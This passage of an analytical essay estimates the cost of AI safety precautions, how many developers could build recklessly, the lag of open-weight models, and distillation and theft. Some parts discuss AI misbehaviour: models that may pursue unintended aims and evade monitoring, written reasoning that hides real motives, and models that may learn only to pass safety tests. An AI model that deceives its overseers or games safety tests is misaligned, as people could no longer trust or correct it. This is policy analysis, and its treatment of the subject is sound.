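| Superalignment's reported 1–2% | 1.01–1.02 | 2–5 days | Other safety teams |
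| **Running (g = 2.56)** | | | |
| Anthropic's filters, 2025 | 1.24 | 30 days | Development, wrongly refused requests |
| Anthropic's filters, 2026 | 1.01 | 1 day | Development, wrongly refused requests |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, highest share | 1.19 | 25 days | Development |
| **Delay** | | | |
| OpenAI's August pause | – | 14 days | Largest run, still on hold |
| OpenAI's September–October pause | – | 11 days | The abandoned run |

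A developer that did alignment training on InstructGPT's scale and monitored all of its training compute would have a k of about 1.22 and a gap of 48 days. Adding both pauses would increase the gap to 73 days.

### Whether anyone has paid for the hard part

These figures would be an upper limit on the safety overhead only if the precautions they cover were enough. Outside reviewers doubt that they are enough for the most capable models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR, the testing organisation whose task-length measurements appeared earlier, reviewed the argument in October.

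Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

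This matters for k because a developer doesn't have to pay for its model's limited capability. If a model couldn't carry out a harmful plan without being caught, its developer can argue that it is safe while spending very little. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an argument of this kind. Once that claim stops being true, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on evidence about the model's aims, and METR found neither strong enough to support the safety argument. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

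That point may be close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much greater access to Anthropic's data, again found that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

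One can read the small overheads as good news. Anthropic's researchers cut the compute needed to run a strong filter more than fortyfold. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, which would let its safeguards improve as the models do. If solving the remaining problems adds similarly small overheads, careful developers will be only weeks behind reckless ones.

The other explanation is that companies have so far adopted precautions with small overheads and left the harder safety work for later. There is some direct evidence that they choose precautions by their overhead. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first filters were less practical to deploy because of their overhead of about 23% and their refusal rate. If companies avoid precautions with overheads that large, a survey of the precautions in use will find small overheads even if making AI safe would require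 much larger ones.

The precautions that companies do pay for also fail in ways that money alone may not fix. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the run continued for another two and a half hours. That engineering fault is probably cheap to repair. A harder problem is that the monitoring depends partly on the reasoning a model writes down, which doesn't always reflect the model's real motives, according to research by Anthropic and others cited in Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions.

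A developer also cannot easily tell when it has spent enough on safety. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests.

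The evidence best supports the optimistic reading for filters against misuse, where people can attack the system and count how often they succeed. It supports the pessimistic reading for models that might deceive their developers, because nobody has yet shown that any amount of spending makes such a model safe. The overheads measured so far can't rule out either a k of 1.2 or a k of 4 for those models. At g = 1.5, a k of 1.2 would put careful developers 44 days behind, and a k of 4, the value used earlier to illustrate a peak in the safety tax, would put them 11 months behind.

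## How many developers can afford to build during the gap

A careful developer's delay is dangerous only if a reckless developer can build the system in the meantime. How many developers can build it depends on the affordability threshold, which is the smallest budget that covers the system's cost at a given date, and on how many developers have budgets near that threshold.

### What a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs

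Consider a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the chips average 40% of that, the run needs

10²⁵ / (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 7.0 million GPU-hours,

which is about 3,200 chips for three months. At $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals that EconoTimes reported in mid-October 2026, the run costs $19 million. With a k of 1.5, the safe build costs $29 million. (These prices, and the counts and probabilities calculated below, are arithmetic from stated assumptions and not published results.)

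The cost of the unsafe build depends heavily on the 40% figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a range of 20% to 60%, which would put the cost at $38 million for 20% and $13 million for 60%.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, provides a check on the $19 million estimate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training time of 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and a cost of $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that the run used about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed, 10²⁵ FLOP would take 9.6 million chip-hours and cost $26 million at the October price. DeepSeek's chips averaged about 29% of their 16-bit peak speed, so $19 million may be a little low.

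Both figures cover only the final run. DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier research and its trial runs of different designs, algorithms and data. A developer also has to pay its staff, obtain training data and repeat any runs that fail. If all this costs twice as much as the final run, the unsafe build costs about $58 million. The safe one costs $86 million if the 50% overhead applies to everything.

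Knowing the price of 10²⁵ FLOP also isn't enough to know the price of a particular capability. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* describes its performance as comparable to or worse than DeepSeek-V3's. At the October price, the GPU-hours for Llama would cost $85 million and those for DeepSeek-V3 less than $8 million.

### Why the number of entrants doesn't depend on the speed of the decline

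Suppose that the number of developers who can pay a sum B is

N(B) = A · B^(−b),

where A is a constant and b is the budget exponent. If b is 1, halving the required budget doubles the number of developers who have it.

During the gap, the cost of the unsafe build falls from c to c/k. By the end, the number who can afford it has grown to

N(c/k) = A · (c/k)^(−b) = k^b · N(c).

The number of developers who can afford the unsafe build by the end of the gap doesn't depend on g, the rate at which costs fall, because a faster decline shortens the gap and speeds up the arrival of new developers by the same factor. For example, if 20 developers can afford the unsafe build at the start, b is 1 and k is 1.5, then 30 can afford it at the end. If only hardware improves, the additional ten arrive over 12 months, a little less than one a month. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, they arrive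 over 3.2 months, about three a month.

The next table gives the number of new developers who can afford the unsafe build by the end of the gap, starting from 20.

| Safety overhead (k) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 37 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 140 |

The cancellation holds for any distribution of budgets, not only a power law. The entrants are always the developers with budgets between c/k and c, and g determines only how quickly the price falls through that range. The cancellation also holds if every budget grows at the same rate, because that growth shortens the gap and speeds up the arrivals just as cheaper compute does.

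We can also picture developers in a queue, with the richest at the front. If everyone else is reckless, taking precautions multiplies a developer's place by k^b. With k at 1.5 and b at 1, the developer in 20th place drops to 30th, and the one in second place drops to third. Developers near the front lose very few places, which is why precautions seem much more affordable to them.

A similar calculation gives the number of developers who, on a particular day, can pay *only* for the unsafe build:

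N(c) − N(kc) = N(c) · (1 − k^(−b)).

With the same values, one third of the N(c) developers, or about seven out of 20, can build only by skipping the precautions. This share stays the same as costs fall, but the total number of developers grows at the rate b·g. If g is 1.5, the total grows from 20 to about 90 after a year, including 30 who can build only by skipping the precautions.

Among developers who can afford the build, the share who can't also afford the precautions is constant only if k is constant. If the precautions cost a fixed $10 million, as in the earlier example, that share is 34% when the build costs $19 million, 67% when it costs $5 million, and 91% when it costs $1 million.

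Lowering k reduces the number of developers who would have to wait or find more money to build safely. It doesn't change N(c), the number who could afford to build recklessly. Research that makes safety cheaper therefore helps only if some developers would take precautions they could afford.

### Counting the models

Nobody publishes a list of developers' budgets, so the nearest evidence is a count of the models they have trained. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out. Many of the compute estimates are rough because Epoch AI inferred them from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

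Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Eight other models on the list have no numerical estimate, and some of them may be above that level too.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. A month later, Epoch AI made a separate projection, starting from the cost of the largest training run. Its median case extrapolates past trends, and its range for the start of 2027 runs from disappointing investment to an investment boom.

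| Models above | Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | – |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | – |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | About 10 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |

The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP has done reasonably well so far. By the middle of 2025, the count had passed the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. If all 22 doubtful models qualified, it would have been 55, above their median. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the count looks closer to the low end of their range. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded that level.

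One possible reason is that companies became less eager to make their initial training runs bigger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that larger runs no longer brought enough improvement, and the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. However, it argues that the race to scale up isn't over.

The forecasts for 2026 are harder to check, because Epoch AI's list stops too early. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the leading models of late 2026 may have taken about 10²⁷. Kumar and Manning expected about two models above 10²⁷ by the end of the year (range zero to five). This evidence is consistent with their forecast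 but is only a weak test of it.

### What the counts imply about b

The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list allow a crude estimate of b. If each developer's largest known run indicates what it can afford, we can calculate b from how quickly the number of developers falls as compute rises. Between 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the number falls from 12 to 9, so b is ln(12/9) / ln(1.5), or 0.71.

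| Largest run is at least | Developers | b, measured from 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 | – |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 0.71 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 0.58 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 0.54 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 0.78 |

With b between 0.5 and 0.8 and k at 1.5, four to eight developers would join the original 20 during the gap, instead of ten. But adding or removing one or two developers would change any of these estimates of b considerably. For example, the last estimate would be 0.48 if OpenAI and Google had each trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by then.

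Counting models instead of developers gives a wider range. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, about 33 above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶. The implied exponent b is 0.5 between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.2 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so a single value doesn't describe the whole range.

Kumar and Manning's data suggest why. In the years they studied, each tenfold step up in model size received about ten times as much total compute, so each size class contained about the same number of models. In 2023 there were 5 models within a factor of about three of the largest, 11 within a factor of ten and 17 within a factor of about thirty. Each step down added about six models, whereas a power law would have multiplied the number by the same factor each time. On this pattern, b is high near the frontier and lower further below it. Some of this fall is an artefact, though, because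 the database includes only notable models and misses many small ones. Of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, only 156 counted as notable.

The more serious problem is that a list of models shows who chose to train one, rather than who could afford to. Thousands of companies could raise $19 million, but most have no interest in training a large language model. The oil company Aramco is on the list, but plenty of companies with as much money are not. If the price fell to $2 million, far more companies could pay, but the number that did might hardly change. The true b for ability to pay is therefore probably higher than the one in the table, at least at small budgets, and the b for developers who want to build could be lower.

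Changes over time don't help much in estimating b either. The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP rose from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later. If cheaper hardware alone had caused that, at the usual 49% a year, b would have to be about 4.5. More likely, budgets grew very fast, and the count is cumulative, so it keeps rising even if the same few companies do all the training. Epoch AI also found that the spread of compute across models varies so much from year to year that using a different year's spread can change a forecast by a factor of two.

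A b of 1 is a reasonable round number, and 0.5 to 1.2 is a plausible range. Across that range, the total at the end of the gap would be 24 to 33 developers if k is 1.5, and 40 to 106 if k is 4. The uncertainty about b therefore matters most if safety turns out to be expensive.

### If talent or chips set the pace

The result that g drops out assumes that a lack of money is what keeps developers from building. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming bans on shipments of advanced chips. Other developers may lack people who know how to run thousands of chips for months without ruining the model.

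If such shortages let in a fixed number of new developers each year, e, whatever the price, then the number who enter during the gap is

e · T = e · ln(k) / g.

Here g matters because faster declines in compute costs shorten the gap, which helps careful developers by leaving less time for rivals to appear. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list arrived in a little over two years after GPT-4's release, or about five a year. With a k of 1.5, five would enter at that pace during a 12-month gap, but only one or two during a 3.2-month gap.

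There is good evidence that chips are hard to get. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the total, much of it rented from those cloud companies. As described earlier, some customers in early 2026 couldn't find even 64 chips to rent, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about fifty times as many.

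But the shortage is more about access to chips than about how many exist. Under one of Epoch AI's assumptions about how long chips take to install, about 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy less than 0.03% of them for three months. A developer willing to outbid others can usually get that many eventually, in which case the shortage means it pays a higher price.

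Technical skill also spreads between developers. Kumar and Manning note that xAI, Inflection and Mistral were relative newcomers when they joined the companies training the largest models. DeepSeek's models came close to the best ones despite American export controls. Developers publish many of their methods, and employees who know the unpublished ones change jobs, so a technique that only three companies have mastered this year may be routine in a few years.

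Both accounts can be right, at different times. For the newest capabilities, or during a few months of chip shortage, the number of capable teams with access to chips can hardly change, so a shorter gap means fewer rivals. For a capability that the frontier companies reached two or three years ago, methods and chips are much easier to get, and money probably decides who can build. This second situation matters more to people who worry about small budgets, and in it a faster decline in costs doesn't protect careful developers.

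### From a count to a chance

Having more developers is dangerous even if nearly all of them are responsible. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with a climate example. Twenty nations can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide this would be a mistake, but one decides that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the particles, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

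In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an action whose true value, V, is negative. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, so each agent has some probability p of wrongly thinking that the action is worthwhile. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The agents are all trying to serve the common good, and their estimates are unbiased, but the group still acts too often because the most optimistic agent decides whether the action happens. If the action's harm equals one standard deviation of the estimation errors, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

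The same formula applies to developers who are reckless for other reasons, such as profit. Suppose each developer who can afford the unsafe build has an independent 5% chance of being reckless. The chance that at least one is reckless is then 64% with 20 developers and 79% with the 30 at the end of the gap.

| Chance that each developer is reckless | 5 developers | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
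| 1% | 5% | 18% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The ten entrants matter most in the upper rows, where each developer is less likely to be reckless. If each has a 20% chance of being reckless, the first 20 almost certainly include a reckless one, and the next ten change little. The gap also accounts for only part of the growth in the number of developers. In the example where 20 developers become 90 within a year, if each has a 5% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless passes 98% whether or not the careful ones have caught up. This is a reason to care about the period before a capability becomes cheap, when few developers can build it.

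The 5% chance of recklessness is invented, and it probably varies between developers. A developer who can afford the safe build loses some money by choosing it, while one who can't must wait or give up the project. Suppose the chance of recklessness is 5% for each of the 13 developers who can afford the precautions and 20% for each of the 7 who can't. The chance that at least one developer is reckless is then 89%, compared with 64% if each of the 20 has a 5% chance.

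The assumption that developers' choices are independent is more doubtful. Developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and watch their competitors. In one hypothetical case, there is an even chance that the danger is obvious and nobody is reckless, and an even chance that it is unclear and each developer has a 10% chance of being reckless. Each developer's overall chance of being reckless is still 5%, but the chance of at least one reckless developer is 44% with 20 developers and 48% with 30. The ten entrants therefore add 4 percentage points instead of 14. Correlation can also increase the risk, if one company's decision to cut corners persuades others to follow.

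One reckless developer does not guarantee a catastrophe. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of building recklessly, and each reckless build had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 10% with 20 developers and 14% with 30. The total grows almost in proportion to the number of developers because each one adds only a small risk.

Bostrom and colleagues think well-meaning agents can correct for the unilateralist's curse by sharing what they know, deferring to the group, or demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. A rational agent should ask what the action is worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a sole agent would go ahead on any positive estimate. With two agents, the estimate should be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least 1. Developers who follow such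 a rule become more cautious as their number grows, so p falls as N rises. But they must know roughly how many others could build, and they must care about the common good, so a developer who skips precautions for profit has no reason to follow the rule.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without everyone's consent has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to treating every independent decision as a mistake, and a group that waits for its most cautious member can also miss something valuable. The objection is weaker against the calculation here, which covers only developers who build a dangerous system without precautions that would have made it safe. The calculation isn't useful for estimating risk if the system isn't dangerous or the precautions don't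 work.

### Why legal thresholds miss many of them

Governments could reduce p by requiring precautions, but they first have to identify the developers. Two of the main laws do this with thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

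A fixed compute threshold covers more *models* every year because developers keep spending more. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. California therefore requires a yearly review of its definitions, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

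As algorithms improve, the same threshold covers fewer of the developers who build a *given capability*, which is why Gundlach and colleagues doubted that such rules would keep working. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 10²⁵, the European threshold, in 2.1 years. The same drop takes one year if they improve tenfold a year, and about five years at 1.57-fold, the rate measured for small models. After that, anyone who builds the system with up-to-date methods is below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has already matched Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using less than a third of the threshold amount.

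Falling costs widen the mismatch between who can build a dangerous system and who the law covers. With b at 1, the number of developers able to pay for 10²⁵ FLOP grows by 49% a year, since only cheaper hardware helps. The number able to pay for a fixed capability grows 4.5-fold a year, because algorithms help too. Most of the new builders of last year's dangerous system will therefore have training runs below the legal compute threshold. California's revenue test also exempts many of them from most of the state's requirements. Some developers may avoid the rules deliberately. Brookings reports a concern that companies will keep their training runs just below 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their business to avoid the revenue limit.

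Many proposals would raise the threshold. Bertuzzi reports that experts and European governments have urged the European Commission to update a limit based on the technology of 2023, but that it hasn't committed to doing so. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in November 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this limit is about a hundred times below the leading models and that the cost of complying would fall hardest on small developers, which is the problem of fixed costs described earlier.

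Kumar and Manning consider a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. Covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could manage. They add that the choice of threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. For a capability that is dangerous in itself, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, but this one rises as frontier runs grow. With frontier runs growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the compute needed for that capability falls 15-fold a year relative to the threshold.

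A compute threshold would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve to keep covering everyone who builds the same capability. If it started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would be close to 10²³ FLOP after four years. Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above that level in May 2025, most of them presumably harmless. A regulator would then need another way to identify the dangerous ones, such as testing what they can do.

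## Whether reckless developers need to train a model at all

Counting who can afford a training run makes sense only if a reckless developer has to do the training. It could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and alter. It could also train its own model on the outputs of a better one (a form of distillation) or steal the parameters of a closed model. If any of these is quicker than waiting until a training run becomes affordable, training cost is the wrong threshold for most developers.

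### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since the first closed model with at least the same score on an index of benchmarks became publicly available. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

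A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4. Epoch AI's four-month figure avoids this problem by averaging over every day from January to late May 2026. Epoch AI also allows for errors in the scores by counting an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months.

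The lag also depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

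A model can lag much further behind in one skill than in another. Raschka puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind at its release. But Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment of hacking ability, where the top American models averaged 76.2%.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Raschka and Epoch AI leave out closed models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer than any of these figures.

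### Whether the download or the safe build comes first

If a reckless frontier company builds a new system today, a careful company with the same budget builds it after a time T = ln(k)/g. Everyone else can download an equivalent once the open-weight lag has passed. These two dates are the same when k = exp(g × lag).

The next table uses g = 1.5, the middle rate for training. Its last column gives the budget, as a share of today's training cost, below which a reckless developer gets the system sooner by downloading it than by training it. The last two columns are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from published results.

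| Measure of the lag | Lag | Overhead that gives an equally long safety gap | Budget below which downloading is quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 1.5 | 68% |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | 2.1 | 48% |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | 1.6 | 61% |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 2.1–2.4 | 42–47% |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 2.7–3.5 | 29–37% |

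The overheads that companies have measured or promised so far go up to about 1.25, which gives a gap of 54 days. That is shorter than every lag in the table, so a careful frontier company would have the system at least five weeks before anyone could download an equivalent. An overhead of 4 gives a gap of 11 months, which is longer than every lag, so anyone could download an unsafe equivalent before the careful company could afford to build the safe one.

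The overhead on training hardly matters for developers with small budgets. If the system costs $1 billion to train today, a reckless developer with $1 million would wait 4.6 years to train it, and a careful one with the same budget and k at 1.5 would wait 4.9 years. Both can download an equivalent within months, so when they get the system depends much more on when a company releases one than on their budgets or how fast costs fall.

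A release also gives immediate access to every group that can afford to run the model, whereas falling prices would give groups access gradually. If 1,000 groups can afford to run it and each has an independent 1% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is over 99.99%.

### What is left to pay for

Someone who downloads a model still has to run it, and perhaps adapt it. Anyone with a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, and AISI points out that the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies.

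A careful user's precautions add an overhead to these running costs, and the gaps calculated earlier for running costs apply. But many uses cost too little for anyone to have to wait for compute to get cheaper. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users and build working attacks from them. This cost about $1,000 for each of six versions of the browser. A 50% overhead would add about $500 per version. A group that skips precautions at this price probably doesn't want them, so making them cheaper wouldn't change its behaviour.

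Running a private copy of one of the largest models costs more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At half a byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Renting those chips at the October price of $2.74 an hour per chip would cost about $36,000 a month. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a small company easily could, and it is far less than the cost of training such a model.

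### Copying and stealing

Open-weight models reach the public this quickly partly because their makers learn from closed ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a Shanghai team that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. According to the report, this method, called distillation, can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

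Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, take a stronger view in a joint advisory from September 2026. They accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and conclude that this greatly shortens development and lowers the cost of training. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. If they are right, a developer with no stronger model to copy would pay more than the earlier estimates based on DeepSeek's figures.

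The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

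Judging by Kimi K3, copying can be fast but incomplete. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot trained it on significant data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. American and British testers published the first official results, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23, so Moonshot had about six weeks before then to copy Fable 5. But on Raschka's index, Kimi K3 only matched closed models that were available before Fable 5.

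If rivals depend on copying, a careful leader's delay also delays them. Precautions shorten the leader's lead over a rival that trains independently by ln(k)/g, but they don't shorten its lead over a rival that can only copy, because the copy arrives a fixed time after the original. Suppose k is 2 and copying takes four months. If the leader would build the system on January 1 without precautions, the copy would appear on May 1. Precautions move the leader's date to mid-June and the copy's to mid-October, so reckless users get the system five and a half months later.

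Waiting works only if every company worth copying is careful, since rivals can copy whichever one builds the system first. Rivals can also do their own research. If a rival in this example could build the system unaided by the end of the year, waiting longer wouldn't delay the rival beyond that date.

A thief who takes a closed model's parameters has the model itself, possibly before its developer has released it. If that developer was in the lead, its head start over the thief ends on the day of the theft, however much richer it is. A careful leader therefore has to count protecting its parameters as part of the safety overhead.

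The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks companies may be able to stop direct copying quite easily, but notes that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act to give American companies more time to develop their models safely.

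### Whether companies will keep releasing models

Companies can stop giving their models away, and some have already kept certain models closed. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models, but according to Epoch AI, Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, is available only through an online service. Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, though it has given away many other models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. Companies can also weaken some of a model's abilities before releasing its parameters. According to Maier, Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits.

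Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), however, reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

If developers stopped releasing downloadable models, only future models would be affected, since people would keep their copies of existing ones. Every developer near the frontier would have to stop, because the one most willing to release determines when everyone gets access, much as a single nation can release sulphate particles that affect all the others in the unilateralist's curse. But governments would have far fewer developers to persuade than there are people who can run a downloaded model. If all the developers did stop, access to new systems would again depend on being able to pay for training, and the developer with $1 million would again have to wait 4.6 years.

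The best models may stay closed. Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep reaching more valuable tasks. That lead helps defenders who have access to the closed models, but it doesn't stop any particular ability from spreading.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. About five months later, Anthropic assessed a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, and concluded that it could also build complete attacks on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 a little below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165.

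Uren had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that progress in open-weight models made such restrictions largely pointless. But the organisations with early access used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so even a critical period of only a few months had some value.

### Whether scarce chips limit the damage

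A downloaded model can do only as much work as its user has chips for. On the assumptions above, running 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 would take about 18,000 H100s, which would cost $36 million a month to rent, if that many were available. The need for chips limits harms that grow with use, such as attacks on thousands of targets at once, but it is little protection against someone who needs the model to succeed only once.

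American policy on chips mostly concerns China. According to Epoch AI, China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. Chinese companies can partly make up for this by renting chips remotely. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment noted that such rentals were legal, even in data centres inside the United States. IAPS's policy analysis *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that they could raise China's compute by at least 60% in 2026.

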